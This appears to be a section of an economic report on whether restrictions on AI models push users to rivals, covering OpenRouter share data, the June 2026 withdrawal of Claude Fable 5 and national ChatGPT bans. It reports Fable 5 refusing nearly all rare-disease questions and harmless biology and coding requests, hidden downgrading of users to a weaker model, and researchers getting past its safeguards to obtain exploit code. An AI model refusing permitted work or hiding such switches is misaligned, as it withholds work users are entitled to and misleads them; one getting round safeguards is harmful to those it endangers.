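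The evidence for new use is weaker than it looks. Total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold in those three months, so a model could lose customers to a rival and still grow. A large app that happened to join OpenRouter in the week of a release would also look like new demand. The early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free and had usage limits, so its first weeks provide little evidence about paying customers. Over a longer period, Demirer and colleagues saw the use of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flatten as the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew.

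Rivals clearly take share over a full year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracked model versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at release. Among those still on sale a year later, the typical version had lost 91% of its share of tokens on OpenRouter. Newer models from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none. But OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the typical version's revenue fell by only 8%.

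How quickly customers switch models also varies by task. In programming, a leading version's share halves in about nine weeks. In role-play this takes about seven months, and in translation the share did not fall during the first year. A programmer who runs into a restriction may therefore change models much sooner than a translation service would.

### Using several models at once

Many customers already use more than one model, so they would not have to find a new provider. Demirer and colleagues report that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure platform using several models in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. For most of these firms, a single model still accounted for over 90% of use, though a substantial minority used a second one for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues think most firms were experimenting rather than regularly dividing their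 work between models.

Even the 50% figure overstates the share of firms that used several providers. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm that used two models often got both from OpenAI.

OpenRouter's customers spread their use more widely. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that 70% of accounts used at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026, so some of these accounts may have replaced one provider with another rather than using both at once. Fradkin found a similar mix within single apps. In the programming tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used most, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's open models also had a substantial share.

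A second model makes displacement easier even if a firm normally gives it only 5% of its work. The firm has already connected the model to its software and accepted the provider's terms, so it can send a refused task there the same day. The Azure figures don't show how often firms did this.

### How prices move users between open and closed models

The most direct estimate of substitution between open and closed models comes from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University. The paper used 27 weeks of data, from late August 2025 to late February 2026, covering 53 models and about 154 trillion tokens.

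Developers rarely change a model's price after launch. Only 0.02% of the price variation in the data came from changes over time, and the rest came from differences between models. To get around this lack of price changes, Lisk combined each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, 20 in all. A product's average price changes more often, but partly because customers switch between the models in it.

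Lisk then estimated a nested logit, which doesn't assume, as the simple logit does, that departing users move to other models in proportion to market share. It groups open and closed models separately and adds a parameter, σ (sigma), for how strongly users stay within a group. When σ is 0, the nested logit is the same as the simple logit, and as σ approaches 1, almost nobody switches between groups. Lisk estimated σ at 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87).

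With Lisk's estimates, a 1% increase in the price of product A raises the use of another product by these percentages:

product in the other group: 0.211 × A's share of the market

product in the same group: 0.211 × (A's share of the market + 3.5 × A's share of its group)

The 0.211 measures how strongly customers react to price, and 3.5 is σ ÷ (1 − σ). The cross-price elasticity, averaged over the ten largest products, was 0.126 within a group and 0.008 across groups. If a closed product's price rose by 10%, use of another closed product would rise by about 1.3% and use of an open one by less than 0.1%. The elasticity within a group is about 15 times the elasticity across groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.3 to 49.3.

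The same formulas give diversion ratios. Suppose a closed product with 16% of all closed use raises its price slightly. Of the use it loses, about 85% goes to other closed products, 13% leaves the models in the data and about 3% goes to open models. The simple logit predicts that about 11% would go to open models. By these estimates, the division between open and closed models prevented most of the switching from closed to open that would otherwise have occurred.

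The 13% depends on the assumed size of the outside option, which means using a model outside the data or no model at all. Nobody observes that size, so Lisk set the whole market at twice the use in the data. Setting it at 1.5 times hardly changed the ratio between the elasticities. At 2.5 times the ratio rose to 52, and at 3 times σ went above 1, which makes the model invalid. The finding that users mostly stay within their group is fairly secure for markets of up to about twice the observed use, but the exact ratio is not.

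*The Economic Depreciation* found, in partial contrast, that new models within individual apps took share from existing ones roughly in proportion to the share each already had, as in the simple logit. But it grouped models by developer and by capability, so it did not test whether open and closed models form separate groups. Its estimates were also imprecise.

Lisk measured reactions to price, which may differ greatly from reactions to a restriction. A customer can pay a 10% price increase, but paying more does not help someone whose request Claude refuses. If the other closed models, which took 85% of the lost use, refuse the request too, that person cannot switch to them. Lisk's results therefore suggest that a restriction by one closed provider would mostly benefit other closed providers, but they are much weaker evidence about a rule that binds all of them. Kireyev and Vitorino's model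 of refusals, in which open models get the risky requests that closed ones refuse, is closer to that case.

### The growth of open and Chinese models

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test score in 2025, but they were still the minority choice on OpenRouter. Their share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share consistently below 30%, which its weekly figures contradict.) The autumn decline followed the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a popular closed model for programming from xAI. Use of other models did not drop immediately after its release, so open models probably lost share more because closed use grew than because users left them.

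Closed models had an even larger share of spending than of usage. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a study covering May to September 2025, in which closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, at an average price of $1.86 per million compared with $0.23 for open models. By those figures, about 97% of the money went to closed models.

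The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% by late July, according to Taboga's estimates. Yet their use nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Use of all other models combined grew from about 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion.

Closed models therefore lost share even though their use did not fall. They might have grown faster without cheap competitors, but much of the new use might not have happened at closed-model prices. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of programming with AI costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. At the lower price, a developer can run an agent overnight on tasks that would not be worth $10 an hour.

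News reports more often give usage figures for Chinese models than for open ones. OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the week of September 7 to 13, 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 61.2 trillion of them to Chinese models and 21.8 trillion to American ones, but does not explain the other 44 trillion (35%).

The national totals probably include only the most popular models, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna alone accounted for 18.2 trillion tokens, which would leave 3.6 trillion for every other American model, including Anthropic's and Google's. If so, the missing 44 trillion tokens went to many less popular models from China, the United States and elsewhere. The Chinese share was then at least 48% and could have been much higher. American models would have been slightly ahead if all the missing tokens were theirs, but that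 is unlikely.

Token counts also overstate the work these models did. About 90% of the traffic of one new model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was cache reads, in which a model reuses text it has already processed. Yicai Global puts the price of cache reads at about 0.6 cents per million tokens, so a trillion would cost around $6,000.

The September figures do not show the open-weight share, because "Chinese" and "open-weight" describe different things. Most Chinese models are open-weight, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 launched in July 2026 only as a service, with its weights to follow. American companies also publish open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron.

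A law banning Chinese online services would stop American firms from using a Chinese developer's own service, but not from running its open-weight model on their own servers.

### How far OpenRouter represents other users

Open and Chinese models are probably more popular on OpenRouter than among business customers as a whole, because OpenRouter mostly attracts developers who want to be able to switch models. Fradkin notes that some popular programming tools, such as Cursor, did not appear in OpenRouter's data, and that apps for programming and for chatting with fictional characters were overrepresented.

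Even large token volumes on OpenRouter are small compared with those of the biggest providers. Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, as Borri and colleagues note, about twelve times the monthly rate of the Chinese models in the September figures.

OpenRouter's data also leave out open models that people run on their own computers and the traffic of Chinese companies' own apps. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites estimates that Kimi's app had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after K3's release, about 86,000 of them in the United States. The data therefore show fairly well how developers who can easily switch behave, but they cannot be used to work out the worldwide share of open models.

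### Why customers chose them

Price is the reason customers gave most often. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the Associated Press that it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs, and the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Agents make price more important because they use many more tokens per task than chatbots.

A low price helps only if the model can do the job. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who used DeepSeek to find business leads, told Chan and O'Brien that more than 90% of people do not need Anthropic's best models. His estimate fits the finding that most tokens go to models well below the frontier. It also fits a theory by the economist Alex Smolin and his coauthors, described in TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026). In the theory, users with low-value tasks move to cheap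 open models, users with high-value tasks stay with premium ones, and those in between may use both. *State of AI* found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where closed models handled the more valuable tasks and open models handled large volumes of less valuable work.

Kimi K3 is a useful test of whether price is the whole explanation, because Moonshot did not sell it cheaply. Taboga compares it with other models on their listed prices and on what it cost to run them through the same set of tests:

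| Model | Type | Price per million tokens written | Cost of running the tests | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight (weights to follow) | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3 was cheaper than the best closed models but cost more than three times as much to test as GLM-5.2. Many customers evidently wanted its capability, because demand still forced Moonshot to suspend new subscriptions within days. Grok 4.5, a closed model, is also cheap. What customers say about a model doesn't always match its measured performance. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said K3 felt "snappier" than Claude Fable, although K3 wrote text less than half as fast in Taboga's comparison.

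Investors seem to have expected K3 to take business mainly from other Chinese developers. In the days around its release, shares in Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.2, fell by 35%, and those of its Chinese rival MiniMax fell by 17%. Contracts that track the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2% and 5%. By contrast, when DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17% because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as another supplier at an existing price level, which would hurt companies that sell little besides similar models.

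This agrees with Lisk's finding that users mostly switch within their group, and Krikorian had been using GLM-5.2 for routine tasks before he tried K3. But the price movements are weak evidence, because company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran moved markets on the same days. The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts also traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may be unreliable.

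The control that open models give customers attracts some and deters others. A firm with its own engineers and hardware can adapt an open-weight model to its private data and keep that data in-house. Most firms lack the staff for this, and many banks, hospitals and public agencies want a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong, which a downloaded model does not provide. Customers may also distrust a Chinese company's service because Chinese law can require it to cooperate with state intelligence. Taboga adds that switching is costly for firms that have built their software and access rules around Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

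None of the customers whom Chan and O'Brien quote mentions refusals or other safeguards as a reason for switching. But Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison company Arena, said that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, shortly after the US government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline, so its early success could be due to its low price, the absence of those rivals, or both.

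## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. Commentators soon argued that this would send users to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. The episode is a useful test of that argument because the withdrawal was sudden and customers had no say in its timing. It also involved a second kind of restriction, filters that blocked some requests before the withdrawal and after the model returned.

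### The launch filters

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had stronger safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the development of frontier models, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's second-best model. This arrangement, called fallback, gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

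Falling back to a weaker model may keep users from leaving, but it makes the better model less useful. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) notes that Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on one programming benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but by only 1.6 points on another, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The second gap was small largely because one in five Fable 5 runs on that benchmark fell back to Opus 4.8.

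Some users got no fallback. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about rare diseases when tested through the programming interface. Across all the tests, the interface listed Fable 5 as the responding model for each of the 1,945 refused questions, so Opus 4.8 evidently answered none of them. A developer of medical software who got these empty replies would have had to send the questions to another model herself, and could as easily have chosen a competitor's model as Opus 4.8.

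Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs for us with customers". A firm with confidential data might leave over this rule even if the model never refused its requests.

The loudest protest was about secrecy. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical document published with the model, that the limits on developing frontier models would "not be visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained of having his access "rug pulled in an under the table fashion". AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. According to Constantin, the company dropped the hidden enforcement within about two days but kept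 the limits.

Anthropic changed course too quickly to have been reacting to lost revenue. Public criticism is a more likely cause, as it was when OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Switching users to a weaker model without telling them may reduce displacement at first, because users who don't know about the switch have no reason to leave. Those who find out may distrust later answers.

### The export-control order

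On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

*当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大* (赵), a Chinese financial news article, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a section of the export rules on foreign military intelligence as the legal basis for requiring a license before any foreigner could use the models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Amodei had resisted requests from the Trump administration to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

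The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed no special danger. In the company's tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

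If those tests are right, anyone who wanted this help could still get it during the ban. But Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its model back, and the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. Someone who broke through more of the safeguards might have reached abilities that other models lacked. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

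### Tighter filters on return

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Users now saw a notice when this happened, and Opus 4.8 answered instead.

Fable 5 was therefore less useful for some work than in June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Subscribers also objected to new limits on use. Anthropic had planned to let them spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7 and charge separately after that, but it extended their access to July 12.

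This extension probably had little to do with Kimi K3, the Chinese model that drew many customers in July. K3 appeared the same week as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 18, 2026). Anthropic may have expected a strong competitor, but its subscribers were already complaining.

### OpenRouter's figures before and during the ban

Many people expected Chinese companies to benefit from the withdrawal. Shares in Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.2, rose, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said investors had "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created" (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). The rise shows what investors expected customers to do, which may differ from what customers did.

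Chinese models were already processing more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter more than six weeks before the order. Yicai Global counted the week of September 7 as their 20th in a row in the lead, so the streak began in the week of April 27. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) dates the first week in which they overtook American models to February. Open-weight models also led closed ones. At the start of June, a week before Fable 5 came out, they accounted for 69% of the tokens that Tunguz could assign to either group.

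Weekly figures from two articles in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* show what happened next. The articles are 宋 (2026), *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑*, and a follow-up three weeks later, 宋 (2026), *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑*. The rows for May 25–31 and June 15–21 are calculated from the growth rates they report. All figures are in trillions of tokens, and the national totals include only models on OpenRouter's list of the most popular models.

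| Week | All models | Chinese models on the list | American models on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 25–31 | 31.8 | 11.13 | 4.24 |
| June 1–7 | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.20 |
| June 15–21 | about 47 | 18.81 | 5.76 |
| June 22–28 | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 |

Use of the listed Chinese models grew more slowly during the ban than before it. It rose by 27% in the first week of June, before Fable 5 launched. It rose by about 15% a week over the next two weeks, which included the launch and the order, and by 8% in the last full week of the ban. The listed American models processed almost exactly as many tokens in that week as in the last week of May.

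The American total fell by 1.51 trillion tokens, or 26%, between the last two weeks, mostly because of the way the list works rather than because of displacement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off the list from ninth place, which removed all of its tokens from the total regardless of how many developers were still using it. GLM-5.2 had about 1.27 trillion tokens in the earlier week and did not make the list, so Sonnet 4.6 must have had at least that many. Its removal therefore accounts for at least 1.27 trillion of the drop.

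The combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on OpenRouter fell from 72% in June 2025 to 33% in June 2026, according to a report by the research firm Exponential View, which 宋 cites. By eNCA's figures, it was already down to 55% in January. Posts on social media, which seem to have taken their numbers from the report, claimed that American models' share had collapsed from 72% to about 30%, as if the ban had caused it.

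Another claim was that Fable 5's refusals had moved usage to OpenAI within days. OpenRouter's rankings show no sign of a large shift. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 ranked 13th in mid-June, while Anthropic had three models in the top ten. A smaller shift might not change the rankings, which also leave out people who switched from Claude's app to ChatGPT.

The shift toward Chinese models also did not reverse when Fable 5 returned. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they accounted for 63% of American companies' tokens in the first week of July and about 60% later that month, up from less than 10% a year earlier. The July figures are consistent with the ban having made little difference, but also with customers leaving during the ban and not coming back.

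### GLM-5.2's gains

Zhipu must have built GLM-5.2 and prepared its release before anyone outside the government knew of the order. It opened the model to all subscribers of its coding service about a day after Anthropic's shutdown, which made the release look like a response to the ban, but 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), a Chinese news report from June 14, mentions that some subscribers had begun testing it about two days earlier. Zhipu may still have brought the wider launch forward in response.

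On June 17, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them, even commercially. 宋 reports that the model processed 2.11 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of June 22, up 66% from the week before. Much of this increase was probably due to the first week being incomplete. If use began on June 17, that week had only five days, and average daily use rose 19%, from about 0.25 trillion tokens to 0.30 trillion.

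Some of GLM-5.2's users may have come from other Chinese models. GLM-5.2 added 2.11 trillion tokens to the Chinese total when it joined the list, but the total rose by only 1.58 trillion, so the combined total for the other listed Chinese models fell by about half a trillion. Use of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most popular model, fell 6% that week. This would be expected from Lisk's finding that customers mostly switch among open models, although a model dropping off the list could also explain part of the change.

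GLM-5.2 would have attracted customers even without a ban, because it was cheap and good. 赵 reports that it scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, just behind Opus 4.8 (75.1) and ahead of GPT-5.5 (72.6). On the harder SWE-Marathon, it scored 13.0, half of Opus 4.8's 26.0. Developers who had chosen Fable 5 for their most difficult work would therefore have had good reason to fall back on Opus 4.8 rather than GLM-5.2.

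Some coverage suggested a stronger link to the ban than the evidence did. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reported GLM-5.2's lead among open-weight models "amid Anthropic Fable 5 ban". Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which 宋 cites, also ranked GLM-5.2 first among open models, with 51 points. But the index measures performance on tests, so a high rank doesn't show that a model gained customers.

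None of the firms that journalists named as customers of Chinese models is known to have switched because Fable 5 was withdrawn. Cheng lists DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens among the adopters but attributes the overall shift to price. Coinbase and Lindy also gave cost as their reason.

The price gap also makes token counts a poor measure of how many customers moved. Tunguz estimated the average price of models used on OpenRouter at about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with about $20 for Fable 5. A customer who moved $1,000 of spending from Fable 5 to models at that average price would buy 2 billion tokens instead of 50 million. A few such customers could noticeably raise the token count of Chinese models while hardly changing Anthropic's income.

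Spending figures don't show customers leaving Anthropic in large numbers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic accounted for about 12% of tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of all spending. Anthropic's total revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters, though it might have grown faster without the ban. In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch had expected the ban to leave Anthropic's most likely financial path almost unchanged, although it thought a long delay to Anthropic's stock market debut had become more likely.

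### What Fable 5's users did

Hua's study comes closest to following individual users through the ban. Hua wanted to find out whether a better model helps programmers finish more work, but the data also provide some evidence on displacement.

Hua studied pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which the project's owner accepts by merging it. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line that names the model used. Hua compared 297 developers whose pull requests named Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

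| Period | Naming Fable 5 | All pull requests with a Claude line |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | – | 6.7% |
| First three days | 82.3% | 16.5% |
| During the ban | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| After the return | 26.9% | 8.1% |

The first percentage column is the share of these developers' Claude-labeled pull requests that named Fable 5. The second is the share of all their pull requests that had a Claude line.

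During the ban, 74.6% of the Claude-labeled pull requests named Opus 4.8, so most of the labeled work went to an older model from the same company, under that company's monitoring. The count includes only Claude-labeled pull requests, so it leaves out anyone who moved entirely to GLM-5.2 or to OpenAI's tools. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the ban, only 84 opened one with a Claude label. The other 169 could have used another company's model, used Claude without the label, or written the code themselves.

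The second column better indicates whether these developers left Anthropic. After a burst of use in the first three days, the share of their work with a Claude line returned to 6.7%, the same as before the release. If the ban had driven many of them away, the share would probably have fallen below that level. This is some evidence against large-scale displacement among early adopters, but the label is a weak measure of how much they used Claude, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description.

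They also had little reason to look elsewhere. They opened about 5.0 pull requests a day during the ban, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. The share merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 than during the ban (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), so losing the model had at most a small effect on this measure. More than nine in ten pull requests already succeeded, which left little room for improvement.

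Merging is a crude measure of quality, because developers merged their own work in 95% of the sampled pull requests. But it does indicate whether the developer was satisfied with the result, and a satisfied developer is unlikely to change providers. People who needed Fable 5 for work that Opus 4.8 could not do may have behaved differently, and a count of finished pull requests would be weak evidence about them.

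After July 1, Fable 5's share recovered to only 26.9%. Part of the shortfall is due to one developer's custom label, which left out the model's name. Among pull requests that named a model, the share was about 41%. At first, subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance, and Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5. The stricter filters may also have discouraged some developers.

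### The comparison nobody has made

The ideal test of whether this ban displaced users would compare customers who had adopted Fable 5 with similar customers who had stayed with Opus 4.8. It would use records of which providers both groups used, and how much, from before June 9 until well after July 1. Both groups could try GLM-5.2 and saw the same prices, but only the Fable 5 customers lost their model.

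For example, suppose that 10% of Fable 5's users started using GLM-5.2 in late June, compared with 6% of the similar Opus 4.8 users. The ban would then explain about 4 percentage points, and GLM-5.2's appeal the other 6. A rise in GLM-5.2's total use would include both effects. Fable 5's return would provide a second test, because customers who had left only because they lost access should have been more likely to come back.

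Even with such records, three days is very little time to establish what customers normally used Fable 5 for. The first users were also probably keener than most to try new models, including GLM-5.2, so the researcher would have to match the two groups on how often they had switched before. To judge the effect on safety, the researcher would also need records of what kinds of request moved to other models.

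OpenRouter could do much of this for its own customers, since it can see each account's use of many providers, but no one appears to have published the comparison. Hua had a suitable control group but could not see which other companies' models the developers used.

A comparison that ended in July could also miss a slower effect. Customers learned from the order that a closed American model could become unavailable overnight, and analysts at Orient Securities, whom 赵 cites, expected firms to favor models they could run themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check the nationality of their AI users. A firm outside the United States might keep an open-weight model as a backup and send it little work until the next restriction. Its displacement would then appear months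 later, and only in data that tracked the same firm throughout.

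## What users did when access or features were taken away

During the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, so most had little reason to go elsewhere. Users lost more when governments blocked whole services or companies removed the features some users valued most. Researchers have measured how people reacted in several of these cases, but they have rarely measured which alternatives people switched to.

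### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT that took effect the next day. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban on April 28, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University, studied the ban twice using public records of software developers' work on GitHub. They published their first results, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force. They replaced those results with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

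Both studies took the change in Italian developers' work from the week before the ban to the week after it, and subtracted the change in nearby countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. In other respects the designs differed:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | about 8,200 | about 36,400 |
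| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Working days after the ban | first two, then three more | first four |
| Main measures | software releases, total activity, code submitted | any productive activity, pull requests merged, issues closed |
| Groups | with or without a listed organization | account opened before 2017 or later |

The first study found that developers who listed a company or research organization published fewer releases (versions of a program packaged for others to install). Between the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the first Monday and Tuesday after it, these developers' chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about 1 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in the other countries, for an estimated effect of -1.2 points. The usual chance was 2.4%, so Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that output had fallen by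 around 50%.

The effect was smaller than that headline suggests. The sample had just under 1,000 such developers in Italy, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer cases of someone publishing a release over the two days. Neither their total activity nor the amount of code they submitted changed significantly. Developers without a listed organization showed no effect. The study also found no significant effect on releases over the next three working days.

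The second study measured whether a developer did anything productive on GitHub on a given day. The ban made no clear difference for developers as a whole. Those with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, did something productive on about 25% of days instead of 23%, and project owners merged more of their pull requests. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but seem to have closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other small tasks. They normally closed an issue on about 2% of days, and the ban lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise.

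These results conflict less than they seem to. Neither study found a clear change in broad measures of output for developers overall. The 50% fall was in releases, which the second study did not analyze separately. The fall also came mainly from people who had joined GitHub before 2016, who resemble the experienced developers who lost a little in the second study.

Between 2023 and 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation changed more than their evidence did. They first thought developers had lost time looking for ways around the ban. They later suggested that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Current models are far better at programming, so a ban today would probably hurt beginners.

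Part of the less experienced Italians' gain may also have been a return to normal. When Kreitmeir and Raschky ran their analysis as if the ban had started a week early, they found that this group's merge rate had dropped by 0.6 points in the last week before the real ban. It then rose by 1.2 points after the ban.

The useful evidence on displacement is how Italians got around the ban. They could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country, or Tor, a free network that hides where a user is. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale of 0 to 100, and over the working week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to detect, rose by almost 10%, while use of its ordinary ones barely changed.

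Neither study shows how many people reached ChatGPT this way or moved to another tool. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, but Google had not yet released Bard in the European Union, according to Surfshark's *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026). Italians who wanted a chatbot as good as ChatGPT had few alternatives in April 2023, so getting around the ban was more attractive than it would be now.

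### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In the early months, users needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists from using ChatGPT.

The researchers could not see anyone's ChatGPT account, so they looked for ChatGPT's style in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT polish them. Then they trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, in which ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The classifier uses four standard statistical methods to estimate the probability that ChatGPT was involved, and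 flags an abstract if the average of the four estimates is above 50%.

The classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. These errors were no more common in restricted countries than in permitted ones, so they should not explain the higher use there. By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from permitted countries. Over the whole period, after accounting for subject and month, use in restricted countries was higher by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points in computing, physics and related fields.

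Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective, but use in China might have been higher still without it, because Chinese scientists have more reason than most to want help with English. To allow for this, they compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones. This only partly solves the problem, because China differs from South Korea or Japan in more than access to ChatGPT. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison depends heavily on one country.

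It is also hard to be sure which model the scientists used. In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot, the study found no significant difference between restricted and permitted countries. This is weak evidence because hardly any scientists were using ChatGPT yet. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged only slightly more abstracts than it had before the release. Other models arrived from February 2023, although Google's had similar geographic limits. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major legal alternative in China, opened to the public only at the end of August, so the high Chinese use before then was probably mostly circumvention. Some of the later use may have been displacement to Chinese models.

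Bao and colleagues report that people got around the restriction by using sellers who offered approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable internet addresses, or servers that passed requests on to ChatGPT. Scientists who need to publish in English have a stronger reason to pay for this than casual users do, so the restriction may have kept out many people whom the study could not observe.

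### Blocks on Grok and bans at work

In early 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok because it could generate sexually explicit deepfakes (fake images of real people). The blocks lasted several weeks, according to Surfshark, which sells VPNs and so has an interest in publicizing such blocks. Surfshark gives no figures on what Grok's users did during the blocks.

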